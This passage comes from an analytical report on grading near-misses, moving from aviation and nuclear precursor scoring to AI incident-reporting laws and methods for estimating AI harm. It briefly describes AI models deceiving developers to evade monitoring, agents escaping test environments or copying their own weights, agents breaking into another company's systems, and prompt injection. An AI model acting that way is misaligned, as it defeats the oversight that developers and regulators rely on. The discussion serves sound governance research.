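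Karanikas and Kaspers similarly report that only 4 of 14 pilots could serve reliably as experts. Their paper and the one by Badanik and colleagues both describe 14 pilots whose judgements were weighted by software, so they may be reporting the same exercise. With the settings that Badanik and colleagues used, the software drops pilots whenever doing so improves the combined estimate, so a pilot given no weight isn't necessarily a bad judge.

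The known-answer questions may also test the wrong skill. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes a long dispute over this method. Its critics, Bolger and Rowe, argue that the questions mainly reward people who are good at expressing uncertainty, even if they may know less about the subject than their colleagues. Cooke, who developed the method, replies that it is meant to find people whose stated uncertainty is realistic. A pilot could easily misjudge the number of flights in the world and still know which approaches nearly ended in a crash.

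*Do experts agree when assessing risks?* concludes that experience is not the same as expertise, and that airlines should train their staff in published methods of expert judgement. Rae and Alexander agree that good questioning methods help, and so does combining several people's estimates. They found no evidence that fuzzy algorithms or other complicated processing work better than simple ways of combining the estimates. The fuzzy version of the ERC grid may therefore smooth the boundaries between categories without making the scores more accurate.

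Analysts also disagree about causes. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* took a widely used system for classifying the human factors behind incidents and tested it in military air traffic control. Agreement on the categories was low at best, both among the controllers and among the human factors specialists. The paper adds that organisations in hazardous industries rarely carry out and report such tests.

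Few published cases show the NRC and a reactor's operator scoring the same event independently. The thirtyfold dispute of 1982 was about an accident rate rather than the score of a single event, and the operator of South Texas commented after seeing the NRC's draft. The NRC itself sometimes scores an event more than once. Besides the two programmes already described, it has a third that estimates an event's risk within several days to help decide how much inspection the event needs. The NRC expects these early figures to change as inspectors learn more.

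The NRC's two estimates for the South Texas power loss, 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, were fairly close. But all three programmes use the same plant models, the same manual and similar assumptions. If the model of a plant is wrong, their estimates will probably all be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement is weak evidence that the score is accurate.

### The hole in the lid at Davis-Besse

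In early 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid. Only a stainless-steel liner, about a centimetre thick, still held in the coolant. The corrosion had gone on for years without adding to any precursor score. Risk models included coolant leaks, but their leak frequencies were based on general experience and did not reflect the corrosion at this plant.

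The NRC calculated the score of 6 × 10⁻³ by analysing three faults together. The lid was damaged, debris could have clogged the sump (the low point from which emergency pumps draw spilled water back into the reactor), and debris could also have damaged the high-pressure pumps. If the lid had burst, the plant would have needed both the sump and the pumps.

An example with invented numbers shows why the combination matters. Suppose the damaged lid has a 1 in 100 chance of bursting within a year, and a sound plant has a similar leak once in 10,000 years. Suppose also that the sump fails 1 time in 1,000 when it is clean and 3 times in 10 when debris can reach it.

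| Fault | Calculation | Approximate chance of core damage in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged lid only | 0.01 × 0.001 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Debris only | 0.0001 × 0.3 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Both | 0.01 × 0.3 | 3 × 10⁻³ |

The faults' combined score is 75 times the sum of their separate scores, so an analyst who scored each report alone would have missed nearly all of the danger.

The NRC did not release a preliminary analysis until September 2004, about two and a half years after the discovery. The result depended heavily on how soon the liner would have burst, which researchers working for the NRC estimated at between two months and about a year of further operation. Analysts had to convert this range into the probability of a burst during the year before the discovery, when the liner had in fact held. The single figure of 6 × 10⁻³ does not show how much the result depended on that step.

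The NRC responds that precursors help to find the missing paths. One aim of the ASP program is to correct the plant models, for instance by adding ways in which faults interact or alternative ways of cooling the core. These corrections improve later scores, but they can be made only after someone has noticed the fault, which took years at Davis-Besse. A low total can therefore mean either that a plant is safe or that nobody has looked in the right place.

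### Shared causes and luck

The NRC's models allow for common-cause failure, though the data behind the allowance are thin. The ERCS has no such adjustment.

Suppose a controller and a pilot each fail to spot an aircraft on the runway one time in ten. If their failures were independent, both would miss it one time in 100. Now suppose fog is present a tenth of the time, and each of them fails half the time in fog and about one time in 18 otherwise. Each still fails one time in ten overall, but both fail about 2.8 times in 100. If the analyst knows the event happened in fog, the right figure for both failing is 25 in 100.

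An ERC analyst can allow for the fog by choosing a weaker grade for the barriers, whereas the ERCS weights are all-or-nothing. ERC, the simpler scheme, is better here, provided the analyst remembers to allow for the fog.

Whether to give credit for luck is a separate problem. The European Commission does so in the ERCS and the ARMS group did not in the ERC, and there is a good argument for each choice.

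A score meant to estimate a probability has to account for luck. The crane load fell while the crew was at lunch, but if someone stands under the load for one hour in ten, a similar drop will hit someone about one time in ten. Scoring the event as a certain death would overstate its seriousness tenfold. The NRC already accounts for chance this way when it multiplies by the frequency of hurricanes.

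The argument against counting luck is that nobody can inspect or maintain it. A manager who gives the empty ground below the crane the same credit as a fence may decide not to build the fence. The credit is also hard to standardise. ERCS treats providence on its own as making an event ten times less serious, but if people stand under the crane for only one minute in a thousand, the true factor is a thousand. When two aircraft cross paths unnoticed, the probability of a collision may be very low or close to one.

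The best approach is probably to include luck in the score at its estimated probability and record it separately from the barriers. The total would then be right on average, and readers could still see in which events only luck prevented a catastrophe.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, gives the full argument against linear accident models in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats safety as a control problem, in which an accident happens when a system of people, software and equipment fails to keep its own behaviour within safe limits.

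The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is a standard example. The most likely explanation is that the lander's legs jolted as they unfolded, which set off the touchdown sensors. Although the sensors and the software both worked as intended, the software registered the jolt as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still well above the ground.

Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, makes a related argument in *Barriers and Accident Prevention* (2004). People constantly adjust their work to cope with time pressure and missing resources, and these adjustments usually help. Occasionally, several of these adjustments coincide and reinforce one another. On this view, an accident may have no initiating event to put at the start of an event tree.

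Leveson also disputes the assumption that barriers fail independently. When a pesticide plant at Bhopal in India released toxic gas in 1984, its refrigeration unit was switched off, its flare tower was disconnected and its gas scrubber was on standby. Multiplying the usual failure rates of three such devices would have given a tiny probability that all three would fail together. But cost-cutting and poor maintenance had weakened them all, and no diagram of the equipment would have included those causes.

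Aviation has had a milder version of the problem. Tamuz describes how analysts at the US Aviation Safety Reporting System noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s. The pilots had followed the procedure, but the distance it prescribed was too short. The warning didn't reach the right officials at the aviation regulator, who acted only after several accidents.

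A barrier score could still have picked out the worst of these encounters. If the pilots of an airliner with more than 100 people on board regained control only at the last moment, the ERCS would rate the event X1, because almost nothing else remained to prevent a crash. The analyst wouldn't need to know why the air was so rough. Milder encounters would be harder to score correctly. If the crew noticed the turbulence early, the analyst would count several remaining protections, without knowing that the rule meant to keep aircraft apart was inadequate.

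The objection is therefore weaker for the last steps before an accident than for the first. Its strength also depends on the system. A reactor accident can have tangled causes, but the fuel overheats only if the heat can't escape or the reactor produces too much of it. Very different sequences of events therefore pass through a small number of states, which an event tree can represent well. In systems without such a bottleneck, analysts have to guess the last steps as well as the first.

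The critics' own methods don't replace the scores. Leveson's approach can find dangerous interactions before anything goes wrong, but it doesn't produce a probability, so it can't show which of two near-misses was closer to disaster. An organisation could use her approach to look for accident paths it has missed, then use an event tree to weigh the ones it finds.

### What categories do to a ranking

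Even if the analysts agree and the model is complete, dividing probabilities and severities into grades can put events in the wrong order. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a typical grid of these grades can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

His most striking result concerns hazards whose severity rises as their probability falls. Take a grid that measures both on a scale from 0 to 1 and divides each scale at 0.5. The grid rates a hazard "low" if both values are below 0.5, and "medium" if only one is. Risk is the product of the two. Now suppose that the two values for every hazard add up to 0.75:

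| Probability | Severity | True risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

Every "low" hazard on that line is riskier than every "medium" one, so a manager would do better to pick at random. This pattern is extreme, but worse accidents are often less likely.

The ERC can produce the same kind of error. Suppose analysts rate barriers "limited" whenever the chance of an accident was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. An event with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing three people counts as catastrophic and scores 100. An event with a 1 in 100 chance of killing two people counts as major and scores 20. The second event gets a fifth of the first event's score, although its expected number of deaths is nearly seven times as high (0.02 compared with 0.003).

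Adding up the scores doesn't remove the error. An airline with 100 events of the first kind gets 10,000 points, and an airline with 100 of the second kind gets 2,000, although the second airline had nearly seven times as many expected deaths. Errors cancel out in a total only if some scores are too high and others too low. Here a whole class of events always gets too much weight, so collecting more reports makes the wrong answer look more certain.

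Cox also derived conditions for a grid that at least separates the worst risks from the mildest. One is that no red box may share an edge with a green one, because two almost identical hazards on either side of that edge would get opposite ratings. The ERCS satisfies this condition with the colours the regulation suggests, since a yellow box always lies between red and green. That makes its colours a reasonable guide to urgency, but it doesn't justify adding up the numbers behind them.

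The NRC avoids most of this problem by calculating a probability for each event instead of choosing a box, except when it uses the colour assigned to an inspection finding.

### Lucky escapes as evidence of safety

The alternative to a formal score is usually someone's impression of the event, and experiments suggest that a safe ending distorts such impressions. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) describes an experiment in which participants, some of whom worked for NASA, assessed an imaginary manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version of the story, including skipping a review under time pressure, but the ending varied. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, a design flaw caused a problem, and the craft survived only because of where the sun happened to be. In the third,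 the flaw destroyed the mission.

Participants rated the manager whose mission escaped failure by luck about as highly as the one whose mission had no problems, and much more highly than the one whose mission failed. The quality of the three managers' decisions was identical, but the near-miss had revealed a flaw that the problem-free mission had not. Learning of that flaw should have lowered participants' opinion of the lucky manager.

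In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a possible dust storm. Those who learned that earlier drives had ended safely were more willing to take the risk, even though everyone had received the same odds of damage. They seem to have accepted the stated probability but felt less worried by it.

A single safe outcome is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a manager thinks that a certain fault has either a 1% or a 20% chance of ending in disaster, and considers both equally likely. The average is 10.5%. After one safe outcome it should fall only to about 9.5%, and after ten in a row to about 3%. Managers make a mistake if they are as reassured by one safe outcome as they should be by ten, or if they still take reassurance from past safe outcomes when the odds are already known.

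The description of a near-miss also affects how people respond to it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin used scenarios about hurricanes and deep-water drilling. Participants took more risks after a near-miss if they saw it as a disaster that hadn't happened, but took more precautions if the description made clear that a disaster had almost happened.

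*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) provides some evidence of this outside the laboratory, using data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near-misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near-misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger. The study is observational, so something else may explain the difference, but the result matches the experiments.

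A formal score can help most with those inconspicuous events, such as a smooth reactor trip with a broken emergency pump, because the analyst has to state what accident was possible and what would have prevented it.

But the analyst usually knows the outcome too. Someone who knows that the aircraft landed safely may rate its barriers "limited" instead of "minimal", which cuts the ERC score to a fifth. The score makes this bias harder to notice, because readers assume that an official method has removed it. An airline could check for the bias cheaply by giving some analysts a report that stops just before the outcome and comparing their scores with those of colleagues who read the whole report.

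### Ranking, absolute probability and comparison

A ranking can survive quite large errors. Suppose each score has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the truth, in either direction, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The chance that the higher-scoring of two events really was the more dangerous then depends on how far apart the scores are:

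| Ratio of the two scores | Chance that the ranking is right |
|---|---|
| 3 | 71% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 100 | 99% |

An analyst can therefore trust a hundredfold difference but should treat a threefold difference as little more than a hint.

Within one plant, the ranking is often more reliable than the scores, because some of the errors are shared. In the invented plant with two diesel generators, suppose the chance that outside power fails to return is really 0.02, not 0.2. Every score for a loss of outside power is then ten times too high, but those events are still in the right order. The order can be wrong when events depend on different assumptions. A coolant leak with a correct score of 5 × 10⁻⁵ ranks below a power loss with one failed diesel, which scores 3 × 10⁻⁴. After the correction, the power loss scores 3 × 10⁻⁵ and the leak ranks above it.

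Absolute probabilities have no such protection, since a tenfold error in one assumption can produce a tenfold error in the result. Rae and Alexander think expert judgement plausibly deserves special weight only where the causes are local and well understood. An engineer can judge whether a pump would have run with air in its pipes, but has no comparable basis for judging how often an unfamiliar chain of events would end in a meltdown. Few such chains run to completion, so there is little evidence to correct the estimate.

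Comparisons between organisations are weaker still, because organisations use different models, reporting habits and analysts, which produce different errors. Rae and Alexander criticise researchers who use processed expert opinions to declare one company safer than another. If one airline's ERC total is twice another's, its flights may be more dangerous, its staff may report more, or its analysts may rate the same barriers one grade lower. A regulator would need both airlines' analysts to score the same set of events before drawing any conclusion from the difference.

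## What do AI incident rules record about harm that nearly happened?

American reactors get scores because their operators must by law report faults and disturbances even when nobody is hurt. AI developers mostly have no such duty. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) assessed AI reporting rules as they stood in April 2026 and found no binding framework that required developers to report near-misses. The US government has since published voluntary guidance that covers near-misses.

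### The EU's "serious incident"

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must report any "serious incident" to the authorities. An incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four listed outcomes, such as serious harm to a person's health. Near-misses don't count, because they don't lead to any of these outcomes. If an AI system recommends a fatal dose of a drug and a nurse notices in time, the provider doesn't have to report it.

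Gomez and colleagues note a partial exception. Breaking EU laws that protect fundamental rights also counts, even if no one is injured. But they doubt that developers could apply this test, because someone would first have to list all the relevant obligations and work out what a breach of each would look like in a developer's data.

Developers of general-purpose models can also sign a Code of Practice on meeting the Act's systemic risk rules. It names four areas of high risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories have to look for these risks before anything goes wrong, but the duty to report still applies to serious incidents.

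### California and New York

California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. New York's, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect in January 2027. Both cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they define a "critical safety incident" in almost identical words. It is any of the following:

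- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury". (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model.)
- Harm results from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury".
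- A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first three categories require actual harm. If a criminal gang copied a model's weights, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft under the first category until someone was hurt. A nuclear analyst would call the theft a degraded condition and count the risk from the day it began. Gomez and colleagues quote a broader version of the California definition that includes property damage, but that version comes from the law's whistleblower section, and the duty to report is narrower.

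The fourth category requires no harm, which makes it the closest thing in either law to a precursor threshold. It covers deception that shows a material increase in the risk of catastrophe. The NRC similarly judges a fault by how much it raised the probability of core damage, but it uses a numerical threshold, one in a million, which the California and New York laws lack.

Suppose a developer believes that a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this year. A monitor then catches the model hiding its actions, and the developer raises the estimate to 1 in 10,000. Lawyers could disagree about whether this increase is material, because it is tenfold but the chance is still tiny. The increase would be 90 times the NRC's threshold. The states let the developer judge first whether the increase is material, and the developer has an interest in deciding that it isn't.

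The fourth category is also narrow because it requires deception. It excludes dangerous things a model does without trying to fool its developer, and deception that testers set out to provoke. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. California officials said that the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) by GovAI, a think tank that studies AI governance. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

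New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The period starts once they know enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes this as a significant change from California's rule, which applies only when an incident has definitely taken place. New York's rule speeds up reports but doesn't extend them to near-misses, since the developer must still believe that one of the four things happened. An earlier version of the bill might have gone further, since it covered "safety incidents", which could include alarming behaviour by a model, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*.

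Even a reported event would be hard to score. Both states' forms must include fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the company's internal use of the model. Neither law requires a field for how bad the outcome could have been or which safeguards were still working, and neither sets a severity grade.

Both laws exempt the reports from public-records requests, so outsiders won't see them either. California will publish anonymous, combined information each year from 2027, and New York from 2028. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) predicts that current and forthcoming rules will add little to the public data on AI incidents.

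New York opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November 2026. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the public will also be able to tell the state about suspected incidents. Illinois has a similar law that starts in 2027 and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

None of these requirements cover smaller models, though California encourages reports about models below its computing threshold. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue for independent reporting that covers them. They cite a University of Toronto experiment showing that freely available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

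### A federal definition of a near-miss

In October 2026 a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It called this a national security duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the government had not said how it would check compliance or punish companies that fail to report.

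Later that month three federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published the voluntary guidance on near-misses. Hoefer (2026) explains its two main terms in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A *control incident* occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A *control near-miss* is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

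The guidance therefore measures nearness to a loss of control, not to a catastrophe. Suppose one agent escapes its test environment and fills in a form on a public website, while a monitor stops another just before it copies its own weights to an outside server. The first is a control incident and the second only a near-miss, but the second may have come much closer to severe harm. To weigh such events, a regulator would need to consider more than the two labels.

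The guidance also excludes events caused mainly by an attacker, such as someone who plants hidden instructions in a web page that the agent reads. This sensibly separates a model's own behaviour from misuse, but a total built only from control incidents and near-misses would understate the danger because it would leave out every path to catastrophe that begins with an attacker.

### The OECD's hazards and the public databases

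Many of these efforts borrow definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its *Name it to tame it* separates an *AI incident*, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, from an *AI hazard*, which could plausibly lead to an incident. A near-miss is a hazard under this definition, but so is a fault that nobody has triggered, because "plausibly" sets no minimum probability. The definition doesn't distinguish a narrow escape from a remote possibility.

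The OECD has also published *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, a set of 29 criteria that countries can adapt to their own laws. The OECD presents the framework partly as a way to assess the severity and potential consequences of incidents, so it could be used to collect some of the information needed for a score. The European Commission wants its reporting rules to align with the framework.

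Public databases already accept near-misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) quotes the AI Incident Database's definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers events from public sources. Such sources cover crashes and lawsuits, but a near-miss inside a laboratory stays out of the news unless the company discloses it. The databases therefore probably hold only a small and unusual sample of close calls.

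The severity ratings in AI incident rules mostly measure harm that occurred. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, described in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), has data on 1,498 incidents. It rates each incident from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and invasion of privacy. Each kind gets separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the report. None of these ratings measures how close an incident came to something worse.

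The grades can be very broad. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a five-level scale on which level 4, "severe", covers mass casualties up to a million deaths, and financial losses from $100 million to $10 billion. The top grades of the aviation schemes are also broad, but two events in the same grade of the AI scale could differ far more.

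*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) comes closer to a weighted total by giving each incident involving self-driving vehicles and similar systems a numerical weight and adding up the weights by month. The scale is loosely based on the one American police use for road crashes, which runs from property damage to death. But the severity levels came from analysts' ratings of national security implications, and the paper concedes that these seem to reflect regulatory or social impact instead of physical harm. It calls for standard severity scales. A road-crash scale would make the ratings more consistent, but it would still give the lowest grade, or none, to an incident in which a self-driving car stopped a hand's width from a child.

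### Putting reporting rules to the test

Gomez and colleagues designed rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, then tried them out on ten real cases. They started with 27 possible criteria, drawn from AI law and from fields such as public health and finance, and kept eight. An assessor asks these questions in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does a legal exclusion apply, for instance for military use?
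3. Did a model help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that they should be assessed together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
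8. Did a closely averted incident reveal a fault that affects other systems or countries?

A yes to the third question leads to immediate escalation, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Harm at level 4 or above that has spread across borders also leads to escalation. A near-miss identified at the last question leads only to an alert, which means sharing information or offering help. So does an incident that matters to other countries but isn't severe enough to escalate. The assessor discards an incident if AI didn't help to cause it, if a legal exclusion applies, or if the later questions don't lead to an escalation or an alert. Of the ten cases, five led to escalation, two led to an alert and three were discarded.

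In one of the alerts, security researchers found an exposed database at a platform for AI agents. The paper rates the actual harm at level 2 or 3, and the harm if criminals had found the database first at level 4 or 5. Recording both figures is the right way to start grading a near-miss, but the rules don't use the second one. The last question is how widely a fault is shared, so a fault confined to one company wouldn't qualify even if it had nearly caused a disaster.

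The test is also weaker than it looks. The same people wrote the rules, chose the cases and did the scoring, and they acknowledge in the paper that other assessors might judge differently. Two of the escalations, for sexual deepfakes and for psychological harm to chatbot users, are hard to reconcile with the written rules. According to the paper, both passed the severity question once their many small harms were added together, but neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm.

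Its criticism of existing laws is more convincing. It identifies four features that cause authorities to miss dangerous events:

- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** A developer may see a model help with a weapon but have no way of learning whether anyone built it.
- **Judging each incident alone.** Thousands of small harms with one cause can add up to a severe one. EU rules for banks' computer failures already require firms to combine related incidents.
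- **Thresholds that don't work in practice.** The EU's test for breaches of fundamental rights is too vague to apply, while the limits of 50 people and $1 billion in California are clear but so high that they miss a lot.
- **Looking only for single events.** Some harms, such as the effects of chatbots on vulnerable users, continue at a low level with no obvious start. The paper suggests tracking their rate and reporting unusual increases.

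Requiring confirmed harm before acting affects near-misses most. The paper argues that authorities should act before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. It models this on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even one case of smallpox. The paper counts only California's clause on deception as currently applying without confirmed harm, but New York has the same clause.

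A fixed list of triggers is quick to apply and doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability during an emergency, but every event on the list counts the same. A model that gives away one minor step in making a nerve agent triggers the same response as one that supplies the whole recipe. The NRC solves this problem by using its list of criteria only to choose which events to analyse, and then calculating a score for each. The paper's triggers could be used in the same way to choose which AI events to analyse.

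### Proposals to grade near-misses

Other proposals go further on reporting than on grading. GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near-misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of "sufficiently serious incidents and near misses". Deciding which near-misses are serious enough would require grading them by something other than the harm done, since they cause little or none.

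*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. It identifies seven basic choices in designing such a system, including who reports, whether they can stay anonymous, and how far a risk has materialised. The last of these determines which events the system collects, but does not rank them.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* summarises a 2025 proposal by Dixon and Frase to record incidents and near-misses using the same standard fields, including one for the nature and severity of the harm. For a near-miss, that field could refer to the harm that happened or the harm that almost did. Separate fields for actual and potential harm would avoid this ambiguity, which airlines' old risk grids also had.

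Scoring an incident also requires evidence about which safeguards held. The federal guidance calls for companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did and look for root causes, which would give an analyst most of that evidence. But Hoefer points out that prosecutors and plaintiffs can also learn from a candid report what a company knew and when. GovAI therefore suggests trying "safe harbor" arrangements that encourage companies to report early and honestly. The limited immunity for American pilots who report incidents is one such arrangement.

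## How could the chance of severe harm after an AI near-miss be estimated?

The American guidance defines "control incident" too broadly for anyone to estimate the probability of one. Nuclear analysts avoid this problem by ending their analysis at core damage, which is not itself the harm people fear. At Three Mile Island, the core was damaged, but the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactivity. Core damage works as an end state because engineers can tell whether it has happened and almost no severe reactor accident can happen without it.

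### What could play the part of core damage?

An end state for AI should meet the same two conditions. The table gives three candidates. The definitions are only illustrations.

| End state | A definition that investigators could check | What remains hard |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting unauthorised control of a critical system | An intruder, human or AI, still holds administrator rights 24 hours after the owner first tries to remove it | Agreeing which systems are critical |
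| Theft of model weights | A complete, working copy exists on a machine that the developer doesn't control | Estimating what the thief will do with it |
| Usable expert help with a mass-casualty weapon | Specialists judge that the model got someone past a step they could not have managed alone | Finding out what the person already knew and did next |

Theft of a model's weights is the easiest to measure, since a complete copy either left the developer's machines or didn't. It is also the furthest from harm, because a thief may sell the weights, study them or do nothing. Help with a weapon is closer to harm, but the developer usually sees only one side of a conversation.

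Some published descriptions of the danger are too loose to serve as end states. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raises the concern in a risk report that a model used heavily at a powerful organisation might sway decisions, plant security holes in software, or take other actions that "could significantly raise the risk of future harmful outcomes". The concern is sensible, but an investigator could not determine the date on which this happened.

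One event can also lead to several harmful end states. An agent that takes over a developer's servers might copy the model weights and then use the servers to attack a power company. The analyst would need a separate probability for each outcome, because a single figure would not distinguish stolen weights from a blackout.

With the end state fixed, the analyst can ask the NRC's question: given everything that went wrong, how likely was this outcome?

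### Measured closeness: the case of automated driving

Cars with automated driving systems record positions and speeds many times a second, so researchers can measure how close a car came to a crash. Engineers often call the chance that a traffic situation ends in a crash its *criticality*.

The simplest measure is *time to collision*, the gap between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. A car 12 metres behind a van and closing at 10 metres a second has a time to collision of 1.2 seconds. *AgentDrive* (2026), a collection of simulated driving scenarios, takes the lowest value in each episode and sets limits of 1 second for a near-miss and 0.5 seconds for an unsafe event.

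Those limits are conventions. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) notes that researchers agree about the danger only when the time is very short, and that many encounters under 1.5 seconds end safely. It concludes that such measures rank encounters reliably but do not reliably estimate absolute risk.

Extreme value theory tries to supply the absolute risk. Engineers also use it to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. The analyst collects every encounter below some threshold, fits a curve to the way the numbers thin out towards zero seconds, and extends the curve to zero, where the vehicles collide. The usual curve gives the chance of a collision, for an encounter below the threshold, as

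p = (1 + ξd/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here d is the distance from the threshold to a collision, σ describes how far encounters typically go past the threshold, and ξ describes how fast the tail thins out. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−d/σ).

Suppose a fleet records 100 encounters below 1 second, and σ is 0.2 seconds. The answer then depends heavily on ξ:

| Tail shape ξ | Chance that an encounter below 1 second ends in a collision |
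|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7% |
| 0 | 0.7% |
| −0.1 | 0.1% |
| −0.2 | 0 |

A hundred encounters would typically give an estimate of ξ accurate only to about ±0.2, so the same data could fit any of these rows. *Simulating the Unseen* makes the more general objection that the assumptions about the tail are strong and hard to verify.

The curve can also be used to score a single event. When ξ is zero, about 14% of encounters that come within 0.4 seconds end in a collision, compared with 2% of those that come within 0.8 seconds.

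Researchers have begun to apply this to real automated cars. The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how Anis and colleagues (2025) used data from the cars' own sensors to estimate short-term crash risk on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. In 2026 they added near-misses with roadside objects.

Extreme value theory uses only the conflicts that occurred. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) proposes a score to use alongside it for ordinary driving, based on how quickly a driver who is speeding up towards the car in front could react and brake. Nuclear analysts would class this situation as a degraded condition, because the danger exists even if the car in front never brakes.

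Many crashes are mild, so analysts can multiply the chance of a collision by the chance that it would cause serious injury. They read the second number from an *injury-risk curve*, using the expected impact speed. For example, if a hypothetical curve gives a 2% chance of serious injury at 20 kilometres an hour and 30% at 60, two encounters at those speeds, each with a 14% chance of collision, would have about a 0.3% and a 4% chance of serious injury.

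Another option is *counterfactual simulation*, in which the analyst rebuilds the encounter on a computer, changes one thing, such as the driver's reaction time, and counts how often the vehicles collide. Unlike a fitted curve, this can show why the real encounter ended safely. *Simulating the Unseen* argues that correlations are enough for setting priorities, but that designing a remedy requires knowing the causes.

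Most of this does not carry over to an AI agent inside a computer network, where there is no equivalent of seconds before impact. The agent may spend a week needing only one more password for full control and never find it, or it may go from harmless to dangerous in a single step. The statistics also require many comparable encounters, but a developer may have ten near-misses in a year, all of them different.

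### Explicit models of the path to harm

When there is no physical distance to measure, an analyst can list the steps that were still missing for severe harm to occur and estimate the chance of each. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the product of a workshop, divides this work into two tasks. The first is to build scenarios that trace a plausible path from a model's abilities to real harm, and the second is to estimate the risk at each step.

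Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give a complete procedure, which they have applied mainly to cyberattacks. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and method gave 560 possibilities, which the team cut down by looking at past attacks and removing implausible combinations.
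2. Break each scenario into quantities: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each stage of the attack is to succeed, and how much damage a success does.
3. Estimate each quantity for attackers who use little or no AI, mostly from historical rates and cases.
4. Pick indicators of what an AI model can do. At present these are benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
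5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if a given task were the hardest that the model could reliably solve, meaning more than nine times in ten. The team aims for about five levels of difficulty per quantity.
6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each quantity from its range, works out the result and repeats this many times.

In step 5, the experts answer alone, then discuss their answers and revise them. For every quantity, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. The final result is therefore also a range, which allows statements such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year".

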